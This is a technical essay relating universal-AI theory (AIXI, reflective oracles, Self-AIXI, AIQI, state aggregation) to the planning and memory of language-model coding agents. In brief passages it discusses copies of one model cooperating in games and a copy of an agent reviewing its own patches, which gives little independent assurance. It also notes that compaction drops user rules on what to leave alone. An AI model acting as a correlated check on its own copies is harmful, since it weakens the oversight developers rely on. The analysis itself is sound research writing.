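Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p. The program being asked about may also consult the oracle, and may be the same program that is asking. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

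The hard case is a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. A fixed-point argument shows that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

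Wyeth and colleagues use this device to build a set that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Bayesian players whose hypotheses come from this set therefore have a grain of truth. If they know the game and play it repeatedly, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. If they don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, which means sampling one hypothesis according to the current weights and acting for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best reply then tends to 1.

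Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which makes these agents limit-computable too. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is perhaps underappreciated, but they call its reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) credit reflective oracles with letting a theory treat agents like any other part of the environment. They also argue that an agent inside its world faces different kinds of problems from that of approximating AIXI's Bayesian updating.

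### One mixture for the agent and its world

An agent that uses a reflective oracle can have its equals among its hypotheses, but it may still treat its own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its hypotheses are universes, and each universe λ is a single rule that gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's mixture of universes, ρ, then has two parts:

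- the self-model ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's next action after the history h
- the environment model ρ(e | h, a), which predicts the percept that follows the action a

The agent updates its weights on both actions and percepts. Its "embedded best response" is the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model.

This agent conditions on its own actions, which caused the error in the slot machine example. The paper defends this choice by arguing that treating actions as interventions is right for an agent outside the system it models, but would make an agent inside the system discard the evidence its own actions provide. Conditioning also matches current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and offer no easy way to intervene.

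Both positions can be right, because the link between the action and the hidden fact still holds when the agent acts in some examples but not in others. In the records of the two boxes, the expert's knowledge linked the choice to the prize. The model lacks that knowledge, so its own choice is not linked to the prize. If an agent faces an exact copy of itself, their choices are linked even when the agent acts, because both run the same program.

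A grain of truth would also have helped with the boxes. The model of the expert gave no weight to the universe it was actually in, where the player is guessing. If it had given that universe a weight of 10%, its first forecast of a prize would still have been too high, at 95%. But over repeated rounds, the first frog would have ruled out the all-knowing expert, and every later forecast would have been 50%. For the same reason, transcripts of agents that visibly guess and fail may be useful in a language model's training data.

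The paper adapts reflective oracles to universes to satisfy the condition in general. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. This alternative is closer to Solomonoff induction, but it requires all agents to share one prior and allows only a limited number of planning steps.

### Cooperation between copies

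One of the framework's claims concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But an agent that knows it faces an exact copy of itself can reason that both will make the same choice, so it earns 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

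The paper extends this to agents that don't know whether they face a copy of themselves. Let q be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and p the probability that an opponent that isn't a copy cooperates. Conditioning on its own choice, the agent expects 2q + 2(1 − q)p from cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − q)p from defecting. The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates when q > 1/2.

Suppose two copies play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round, and q starts at 10%. They defect at first, but q rises each round they make the same choice. Let 2% of the possible policies, by prior weight, defect for as long as the opponent does, and let each round of defection rule out half of the rest.

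| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 30% | Defect |
| 3 | 44% | Defect |
| 4 | 58% | Cooperate, from now on |

If q had started below about 2%, the same two agents would have defected forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, and the paper uses Occam's razor to argue for a high one. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to specify, a universe with two unrelated agents of that complexity takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of one agent takes only slightly more than 1,000.

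This argument is weaker than it looks because, although each particular unrelated opponent has a tiny weight, there are so many of them that their weights add up. The starting value of q therefore depends roughly on how many bits it takes to specify "the same again", which varies with the universal computer. The copies in the example learn to cooperate if it takes 3 bits, where q starts at about 12%, but never learn to if it takes 10 bits, where q starts at about 0.1%.

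The paper describes such outcomes with a new notion of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them deviated. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the others would carry on as before, it can allow for a copy of the deviating agent to deviate too. In repeated games, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and give every action some probability.

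Outside repeated games with known rewards, the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little. Any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because the agents can hold dogmatic beliefs of the kind Leike and Hutter described. Conditioning on actions can make these beliefs harder to escape, since an agent may treat its own departure from habit as evidence that its universe has low rewards. The theory therefore shows that cooperation between copies can be stable, but it doesn't predict that copies will cooperate.

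### Copies, notes and computable models

AIXI could learn to predict a language-model agent, because the agent's weights, scaffolding and random sampling together form a computable rule, and Solomonoff's mixture gives every such rule a positive weight. The agent itself, however, is short of computation. It could predict a copy of itself by running the same model on the copy's context, but if the copy did the same, neither would ever finish. The paper on the embedded framework points out that a network avoids this regress when it forecasts the copy's action directly. A few explicit steps of "it expects that I expect" may improve the forecast, but no theorem guarantees that two networks' forecasts of each other are consistent. The paper expects practical systems to violate the grain-of-truth condition and leaves open how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

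Copies of one model come closer to the theory's assumptions than agents from different developers do. Both reflective oracles and the alternative require all agents to consult the same oracle, and copies at least share their weights, though their prompts, histories and random samples differ. If a model knew that it cooperates in 70% of runs, it would learn nothing about a copy's independent run by cooperating in one of its own. Its choice is evidence about the copy's choice only to the extent that it is uncertain about its own tendencies. The convergence theorems also cover only agents that plan explicitly with their predictions, whereas most coding agents mainly sample actions from a trained policy.

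Similarity matters even when the copies aren't playing a game. Suppose a developer has a second copy of the coding agent review each patch, and each copy misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If they always made the same errors, both would miss it 20% of the time, and the second copy's approval would be no further evidence that the patch is free of that bug.

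*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is theoretical and doesn't test whether language models reason this way. A suitable experiment would have a model play the same game against a copy of itself, a different model and a fixed program, and would record both its predictions and its choices. The game would need to be disguised, because the twin prisoner's dilemma is well known and a model might only repeat the usual argument.

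Self-delusion is the more immediate concern for a single agent, because agents constantly read their own earlier output. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then returns to cheeseburgers. Scaffolding normally marks which text the model wrote, so training can teach the model to discount that text, but the marks can get lost. Suppose the coding agent writes "cause: clock setting" in its notes as a guess. When a later session opens the file through a tool, the agent receives the guess as a percept. Even an agent that treats its actions as interventions would count the guess as evidence, unless the note records whether a test confirmed it.

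An experimenter can test for self-delusion directly by asking the model how likely it is that the clock setting is at fault, letting a coin toss decide which of two files the model edits, and asking again before the model sees any output. A model without self-delusion should give the same estimate both times. The test requires that the model can't tell that a coin made the choice. Self-delusion would produce the kind of overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents, but their experiment doesn't distinguish it from other causes.

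## Planning: explicit search, learned habits and world models

AIXI chooses its next action by working through every possible future, while a coding agent that samples its next command from a trained policy may not look ahead. The two can still choose the same action, and several theorems give conditions under which an agent without explicit planning eventually does about as well as one that plans.

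### Counting the branches

AIXI's formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts, which is called expectimax. This forms a tree that branches on each possible action and then each possible percept, so A actions, E percepts and m steps give (A · E)^m complete paths.

In the earlier two-step example, the coding agent could edit the code, edit the clock setting or read the log. If each action can return two different outputs, every further step multiplies the number of paths by six.

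| Steps ahead | Paths in the tree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 5 | 7,776 |
| 10 | about 60 million |
| 20 | about 3.7 quadrillion |

Real agents have far more than three actions. An agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token commands, and the tree also branches on each command's possible outputs. AIXI also requires every path's probability under the universal mixture, which no program can compute, even for a one-step tree.

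### Searching a small part of the tree

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the classic approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the universal mixture with a much smaller one and samples paths through the tree instead of searching the full tree.

The predictor is context tree weighting, an algorithm that forecasts percepts one bit at a time. Each hypothesis in its mixture is a tree that uses the last few bits of the history to select a counter. Like the KT code described earlier, the counter predicts the next bit from how often 0 and 1 have followed in that context. The mixture covers every tree that uses at most the last D bits and gives smaller trees more weight. There are over 200 billion such trees when D is 6, yet the algorithm computes their exact average in time proportional to D. The experiments used values of D from 32 to 96. The actions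 help select the counter, but the algorithm never predicts them, so it treats them as interventions, as AIXI does.

The planner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go programs. Before each move, it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the present, follow the tree built so far. At each decision, take the action with the highest score, and sample the percept from the predictor.
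2. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. Continue from there with random actions up to a fixed horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every point along the path.

An action's score is V + C · √(ln T / Tₐ), where V is the action's average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of visits to this decision, Tₐ is the number of times the search chose this action on those visits, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, choosing an action with an average of 0.6 on 80 of them and one with an average of 0.5 on the other 20. The scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action again. Its score is higher because its average is still uncertain. With enough repetitions, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the predictor's mixture.

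One test was a four-by-four grid in which the agent couldn't see where it was and got a reward only in one corner. Four actions and two percepts over a horizon of 12 steps make about 69 billion paths. The agent played almost optimally with 500 simulated paths per move, which took 0.3 seconds. It approached optimal play in seven other small domains, including noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker, although the poker took five million moves to learn. In a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, it learned to find food and run from ghosts but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

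Veness and colleagues also tested whether the search tree was useful. They compared it with a simpler planner that tries each possible next action, continues at random and picks the action with the best average. In six of the eight small domains, the scores differed by 0.03 or less. The largest difference was in a game where the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up, then open the door without the tiger. The tree search averaged 3.97 per move and the simpler planner −0.97. Listening helps only if the right actions follow, which rarely happens when actions are chosen at random. Veness and colleagues suspect that most of their domains required little multi-step planning.

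They name two main limitations. The predictor fails in any environment that short contexts can't capture, and they thought expecting it to handle real images or sound was unrealistic. AIXI explores automatically, but the approximation's search horizon is too short for the agent to see the full value of exploring, so they had to force random actions during learning.

### What language-model agents do in place of the tree

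A language model removes much of the first limitation because it can predict from long and varied contexts. Agents built on language models choose actions in several ways, often combining them.

| Method | Futures it considers | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan | One course of action, revised as outputs arrive | A fixed sequence of actions, chosen again after each percept |
| Sampled alternatives | Several next actions or complete attempts, of which it keeps one | The simpler planner above |
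| Tree search | Several actions at several depths, with real or predicted outputs | MC-AIXI-CTW's planner |
| A policy trained by reinforcement | None that it has to spell out when it acts | A habit learned from earlier rewards |

A written plan can be better than its place in the table suggests. A fixed sequence of actions can't use what the log shows, but a language model can write a conditional plan, such as "read the log, then fix whichever file is at fault", which covers both branches. Whether the model writes that plan or a worse one depends on its training, because the method doesn't compare alternative plans.

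In reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the agent starts work. If a way of handling test failures earned rewards in training, the agent repeats it without having to rediscover why it works. Two theoretical agents are extreme versions of this idea.

### Self-AIXI: improving on predicted habits

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI. It has AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and also a mixture of policies, ζ, which learns to predict the agent's own actions. At each step it chooses

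a = arg max[a] Q(a)

where Q(a) is the expected reward, under ξ, of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. AIXI assumes optimal behaviour from the next step onwards, and finding that behaviour is what requires the tree. Self-AIXI optimises only the current step. Its choice is at least as good as its predicted habit, ζ learns from the choice, and the next decision starts from a better habit.

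This can go wrong when the agent underestimates how well it will act later. Suppose the coding agent must choose between editing the code and reading the log in one repository after another, and any edit ends the task. The code is at fault two thirds of the time, so editing it immediately is worth 2/3. Reading the log is worth p, the probability that ζ assigns to the agent making the right edit afterwards. If p is 1/2, Self-AIXI edits the code. It would have made the right edit after reading the log, but it never reads the log, so ζ is never updated to reflect this.

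Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ converges to AIXI's, averaged over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. The true environment must be in the mixture ξ, and two further conditions apply:

- The mixture ζ must include Self-AIXI's own policy. This is a grain of truth about oneself, and reflective oracles are one way to provide it.
- The policy must be "sensible off-policy". Call the gap between the optimal expected reward and the agent's own its shortfall. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay.

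The second condition is demanding. If γ is 0.99, it allows the worst departure from habit to increase the shortfall by only about 1%. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Planning a few more steps ahead doesn't guarantee convergence either, because for any fixed number of steps there are a computable environment and a universal computer for which the agent doesn't converge to the optimal planner.

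Random exploration solves this problem up to a chosen margin. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random comes within that margin of optimal reward without the off-policy condition, though it still needs both grains of truth. In the example, an agent that acts at random 6% of the time would read the log by chance in about one repository in 50. If ζ counts the way the KT code does, a single correct edit raises p from 1/2 to 3/4. Reading the log is then worth more than editing immediately, so the agent chooses to read it from then on.

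### AIQI: predicting rewards and nothing else

Unlike Self-AIXI, which still predicts percepts, Kim and Lee's agent AIQI predicts only its return for each action it could take next. The return is the total of its future rewards, with later ones discounted. In the coding example, AIQI could learn that reading the log tends to lead to passing tests without predicting what the log will contain.

The agent works as follows:

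1. After an action, it waits H steps, adds up the discounted rewards and rounds the total to one of M levels.
2. It inserts this number into its history next to the action. Because returns become known only later, each of its predictors uses a history with returns at every Nth step, where N is at least H.
3. For each possible next action, a Bayesian mixture predicts the return.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

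Kim and Lee prove that, in every environment of a class, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays at or below any chosen ε with probability 1. The result requires another grain-of-truth condition, that the mixtures give positive weight to the rule that actually produces AIQI's returns. That rule depends on AIQI's own behaviour. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an earlier theorem by Lattimore and Hutter shows that no deterministic policy can have one when ε is below 1/4. AIQI avoids this limit only because it keeps acting at random.

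The theorem is highly idealised. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it requires at most one random action in 10,000, at least 10,000 levels of return, a horizon H of 917 steps and a spacing N of at least 1,307. With only two possible actions, the proof applies only once the predictors' error falls below about 10^−1,680. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this within any practical lifetime. Like the guarantee for BayesExp, the theorem also allows exploration that does irreversible damage.

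AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's experience. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment that has a simple software equivalent. Suppose a full rewrite of a module earns 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise, while a quick patch always earns 0.3. AIQI learns from the logs of a programmer who completes only 15% of the rewrites they start. It correctly predicts an average return of 0.15 for starting a rewrite and chooses the patch, even if it could complete every rewrite itself. AIXI could use the same logs to learn what each command does, and then plan the whole rewrite.

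A language model may make the same mistake if it has learned from human logs which approaches tend to succeed, because those success rates reflect the skill of the people who wrote the logs. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts corrects this if the agent tries the rewrite often enough.

Both agents have done well in small experiments. An approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two. Kim and Lee combined AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in three of Veness and colleagues' domains. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. But it ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000, and Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW a reduced search, so the result is more about how much computation planning takes than how much it helps. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

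### World models inside policies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *General agents contain world models* that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which seems to contradict Kim and Lee. Part of the difficulty is that "world model" has many meanings. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term specifically for estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

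Their agent receives a goal along with its history, much as a coding agent receives a request. A goal is a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of fully visible states and fixed probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

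|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. Suppose the agent must run a flaky test many times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes, either at most 40% of the runs failing or more than 40%. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so the threshold at which its choice switches reveals the failure rate it is acting on. With δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error in this estimate is at most 0.105 when the true failure rate is 50%, and making the goals about four times as long halves this bound.

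The result depends on competence at longer goals, since Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. Even so, the extracted model's average error was low, and it fell as goals got longer, at the rate the theorem predicts.

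This is consistent with the theorem about AIQI. "Model-free" describes how AIQI calculates, whereas Richens and colleagues study what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices. AIQI's guarantee also covers only a single reward, and an agent can pursue one reward well while revealing very little about its environment. For example, an agent that only has to fix the date function will edit it whether a flaky test elsewhere fails 50% or 60% of the time. If AIQI received a new goal with each task and became good at all of them, its predicted returns would also have to contain probabilities like that failure rate. In an environment that meets the assumptions, one could then extract a world model from AIQI even though it never explicitly built one.

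A coding agent has many goals, so it resembles Richens and colleagues' agent more than AIQI. But the theorem assumes full visibility, and a coding agent sees only part of the state of a repository and its servers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result toward partial visibility. The bound is also weak for rare events. If a cleanup script deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, the figures above allow an error of almost 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard without having learned that the script sometimes deletes the database. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not show that the agent plans with its implicit model.

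### A universal predictor with a planner on top

Genewein and colleagues' recipe for a general agent follows the AIXI template described earlier, adding explicit planning and search to a broadly trained predictor. They cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that the predictor could in principle handle most of the planning itself. They leave open how closely current scaffolding matches this ideal and how far reinforcement learning teaches models to make decisions implicitly. They also list "robust planning" among the clear limitations of today's models.

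Developers have put much less work into predicting environments than into training policies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes research on language-model agents as focused "almost exclusively on the policy side". The paper trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and explores both keeping this model separate from the agent and merging the two.

Measurements of language-model agents support the planning half of the recipe only conditionally. Su and colleagues' results suggest that search works better when the model ranks candidate changes well. But the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely distinguish their good patches from their bad ones. Suppose an agent's patches are right 30% of the time, and it writes two independent patches for each task and submits one. It would solve 30% of tasks by choosing at random, and 51% if it always chose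 a correct patch when it had one.

| How the agent picks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 30% |
| With a ranking that is right 55% of the time | 32% |
| With a perfect ranking | 51% |

The 55% is within the range that Kaddour and colleagues measured, though real patches for one task are not independent and may be easier or harder to rank. Still, a planner that ranks this poorly would gain little from a larger search tree. Ko and colleagues' system also fits the recipe, but it avoids this problem by actually running uncertain programs.

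Agents can nevertheless complete very long tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent case in which a 500,000-line codebase was ported from one programming language to another in under two weeks. By Richens and colleagues' reasoning, success at such long tasks suggests that the policy encodes a lot about how programs behave. The port is weaker evidence of foresight, because a programmer can compare the new code with the original at every stage and undo most mistakes. Good habits and frequent tests may be enough for such work, but an agent migrating a live database has to foresee damage before it acts.

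Repeating Veness and colleagues' comparison using a language model would be more informative. In each condition, the same model would use the same number of calls per task, whether for a tree search, one-step alternatives or a single longer attempt. The tasks would need to resemble the tiger game, with an early step that looks useless unless the agent already knows what it will do next. If reinforcement learning has replaced planning with habit, tree search should help little on familiar tasks and much more on tasks whose winning sequences were rare in training.

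## Memory: full histories, context windows and external stores

AIXI bases every choice on its entire history, while a coding agent has only the text in its context and whatever notes or files it can find again.

The fixed bound on an ideal mixture's total loss doesn't hold for a predictor that forgets. For example, a configuration file might contain one of 1,024 equally likely port numbers. An ideal mixture loses 10 bits when it first reads the number and nothing on later readings. If compaction removes the number from the coding agent's context between readings, the agent's model loses 10 bits every time, or 1,000 bits over a hundred readings. The agent may still do its job just as well, because it can reread the file whenever it needs the number.

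### When a summary loses nothing

In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) works out when an agent can discard history without losing reward. Let φ be a rule that turns each history into a state. In a coding agent, φ is the compaction procedure and the state is the summary. Feature reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn φ from experience.

Traditionally, a state must determine, together with the next action, the probabilities of the next state and reward. A chess position meets this requirement if the opponent's strategy is fixed. So does a count of each machine's wins and losses when an agent is choosing among slot machines. An agent that sees only such states can do as well as one that sees the full history.

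Few summaries of a coding session would meet this criterion. For example, a summary might record whether a flaky test passed last time, but not how often it has failed. The chance that the next summary records a failure then depends on history the current summary leaves out, even though the flaky test has no bearing on the date function.

Hutter proves that a weaker condition is enough. Let Q\*(h, a) be the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. Whenever two histories h and h′ have the same state, every action must have nearly the same value in both:

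|Q\*(h, a) − Q\*(h′, a)| ≤ ε

The agent can then treat the state as if it were the whole situation. For each state and action, it averages what happens next over the histories that share that state, and it finds the best policy for this simplified process. In the real environment, that policy falls short of the optimum by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is again the discount factor. If ε is zero, the agent loses nothing, even if its summaries are poor at predicting later summaries.

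In the earlier example, the coding agent reads a log to learn whether the code or the clock setting is at fault, and a wrong edit can't be undone. A summary that keeps the diagnosis and drops the log's 300 lines has an ε of zero for this task. A summary that contains only "read the log" merges a history in which editing the code is worth 1 with one in which it is worth 0, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The bound is also weak for small errors. If γ is 0.99, it multiplies ε by 20,000, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an ε of at most 0.000005.

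It isn't enough for the merged histories to have the same best action. Hutter gives a counterexample, which one can retell as a choice between two ways of fixing bugs:

| | Reward in tidy code | Reward in messy code | Code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 1 | 1/6 | Always messy |
| Rewrite | 1/2 | 0 | Tidy or messy, with equal probability |

For an agent that cares only about the next reward, the quick patch is better in both kinds of code. But if the agent's summary omits the state of the code, it will conclude that rewriting is better. A long run of rewrites earns an average of 1/4, while a long run of quick patches earns 1/6, because the code is always messy by then.

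Hutter also shows how short a sufficient summary can be. If φ records only the value of each action, rounded to a grid, the number of states is at most (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^A, where A is the number of actions and ε′ is the permitted loss. With three actions, a γ of 0.99 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 100, the bound is about 65 bits, or eight characters of text, however complicated the environment is. But computing this summary requires knowing Q\*, and an agent that knew Q\* would not need the summary. The number of bits also grows in proportion to the number of actions, which makes the method impractical for an agent with 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands.

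The result is more useful as a guide to learning φ. An agent that searches a rich set of rules only has to find one that preserves the values of actions, even if its states don't predict each other. *AutoCompact* (2026) takes a practical step of this kind by training a coding agent to decide when to compact and what to keep, first on 1,052 corrected examples and then by reinforcement learning with the task outcome as the reward. The agent solved 39.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, 9.2 percentage points more than the base model. This is evidence that an agent can learn to summarise better from task outcomes, but not that the learned rule has a small ε.

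### The floor under the approximation gap

Hutter's condition protects reward. For prediction, Suwandi proves that a fixed rule for discarding context splits the approximation gap η into two parts:

1. the information that the full history would have added to the summary about each next percept, summed over the episode
2. the model's remaining distance from the best predictor that sees only the summaries

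Training can reduce the second part but not the first, so the first is a lower bound on η. In the port-number example, suppose one training episode in 100 rereads the file after compaction. The lower bound is then 10/100 = 0.1 bits per episode, ten times the gap assumed in the earlier examples of the loss caused by approximation.

The floor depends on how agents behaved in training. If they never reread the file, the floor is zero, but a deployed agent that rereads it still loses 10 bits. Suwandi also warns that coverage concerns full histories. A summary can look just like thousands of summaries from training and still represent a history that never occurred in training.

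For an exact mixture, the second part of Suwandi's gap is always zero, so forgetting can never improve its predictions on average. Forgetting can help a language model, because models tend to reason less well as their input grows, a problem that *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) discusses as context rot. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. Clearing the results raises the first part of the gap and may lower the second by more, although the evaluation measured success, not log loss.

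### Writing the summary before the question arrives

Compaction happens before anyone knows what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game between two players. The first sees the history and sends a short message to the second, who then receives a question and must answer it using only the message. They prove that the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message, whose length computer scientists have studied for decades as one-way communication complexity.

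How much a summary must store depends on which questions might be asked. If the only question is whether the clock setting is at fault, one bit is enough. If the question could be about any one of 10,000 independent yes-or-no facts, a summary that always permits the right answer needs 10,000 bits, even though only one question will be asked. An agent with a fixed task can therefore compress its history far more than one whose user may ask about anything.

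Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items, told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list, and compared it with a Bloom filter of the same size. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for answering such questions, and needs about 10 bits per item to keep false positives to 1%. The service's error rate was close to random guessing, and a control experiment showed that compaction caused the errors. An agent that expected such questions could have saved the list to a file, so the result applies mainly to facts that exist only in the context.

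Each compaction normally starts from the previous summary, so a fact dropped from one summary will be missing from later ones unless the agent finds it again elsewhere. Summarising the full transcript afresh would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time.

### What external memory makes computable

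An external store also changes what an agent can compute in principle. With a bounded context and no randomness, a language model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. No finite automaton can check whether brackets balance in files of arbitrary length. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that adding external memory removed this limit for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, without changing its weights.

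In the proof, the model simulates a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. At each step, its current state and the symbol under its head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

1. The memory is a table of named entries. There is one entry for each cell of the tape, one for the position of the head and one for the next prompt.
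2. Each of the 15 states has its own prompt, made up of worked examples and an instruction. State A's instruction amounts to "write 0, move right and go to state B, but if the symbol is 1, write 1, move right and stay in A".
3. A small program fetches the current prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and queries the model.
4. The model replies with the changes to make. The program finds them by simple pattern matching and updates the table, including the next prompt.
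5. The loop repeats until the next prompt is "halt".

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts with random sampling switched off, and the model answered each one correctly. So if the table matches the machine's tape before a step, it also matches afterwards. By induction, the simulation stays correct however long it runs.

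Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider the earlier result weaker because it relies on an outside program to parse replies and manage memory. In their version, the text is the memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string, its reply is added to the end, and the window moves forward one symbol. Some replies contain two symbols, so the string can grow without limit. Imitating the same Turing machine this way takes 2,027 rules, and gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every one correctly with a single prompt. Something still has to store the string and move the window, but it no longer has to interpret the replies.

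### Computing in principle and learning to do it

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the proof with a Llama 4 model. They then did the same with untrained networks with random weights, training only a code that translates the machine's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can use ordinary language, but isn't the source of its computational power.

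That conclusion also limits what we can infer about agents from universality. A lookup table with 1,857 lines would be universal in the same loop, but nobody would expect it to fix a date function. Besides, a coding agent with a shell already has access to an ordinary computer.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, since some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, failures in the literature are failures to find the right prompt. In the theory of Genewein and colleagues, no prompt can make a model predict as a task requires if that task had zero weight in training. The two claims seem compatible, because the universality proofs break a computation into tiny steps that the model already handles, whereas Genewein and colleagues' claim concerns predicting the unfamiliar task directly.

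A working agent benefits little from the existence of a prompt unless it can find the prompt and follow it reliably. Schuurmans couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably and had to rewrite them all as "if-then". The proofs also depend on checking every case beforehand. If an unchecked agent gets each step right 99.99% of the time, independently, it has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error.

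### What agents forget

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists repeating failed actions, losing track of requirements and drifting away from earlier discoveries as typical failures of agents on long tasks. Each can come from a summary that breaks Hutter's condition. For instance, a summary that omits a command's failure merges a history in which the command is still worth trying with one in which it isn't.

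Salle and colleagues measured the effect of compaction on three benchmarks with very long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of a million tokens, scores barely changed when compaction started at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers.

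An agent's benchmark scores can stay stable even as its summaries lose important instructions. In one of the benchmarks, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of them was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Salle and colleagues used only two programs and had another model judge the summaries, and an agent may still follow a rule that its summary omits. But they found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

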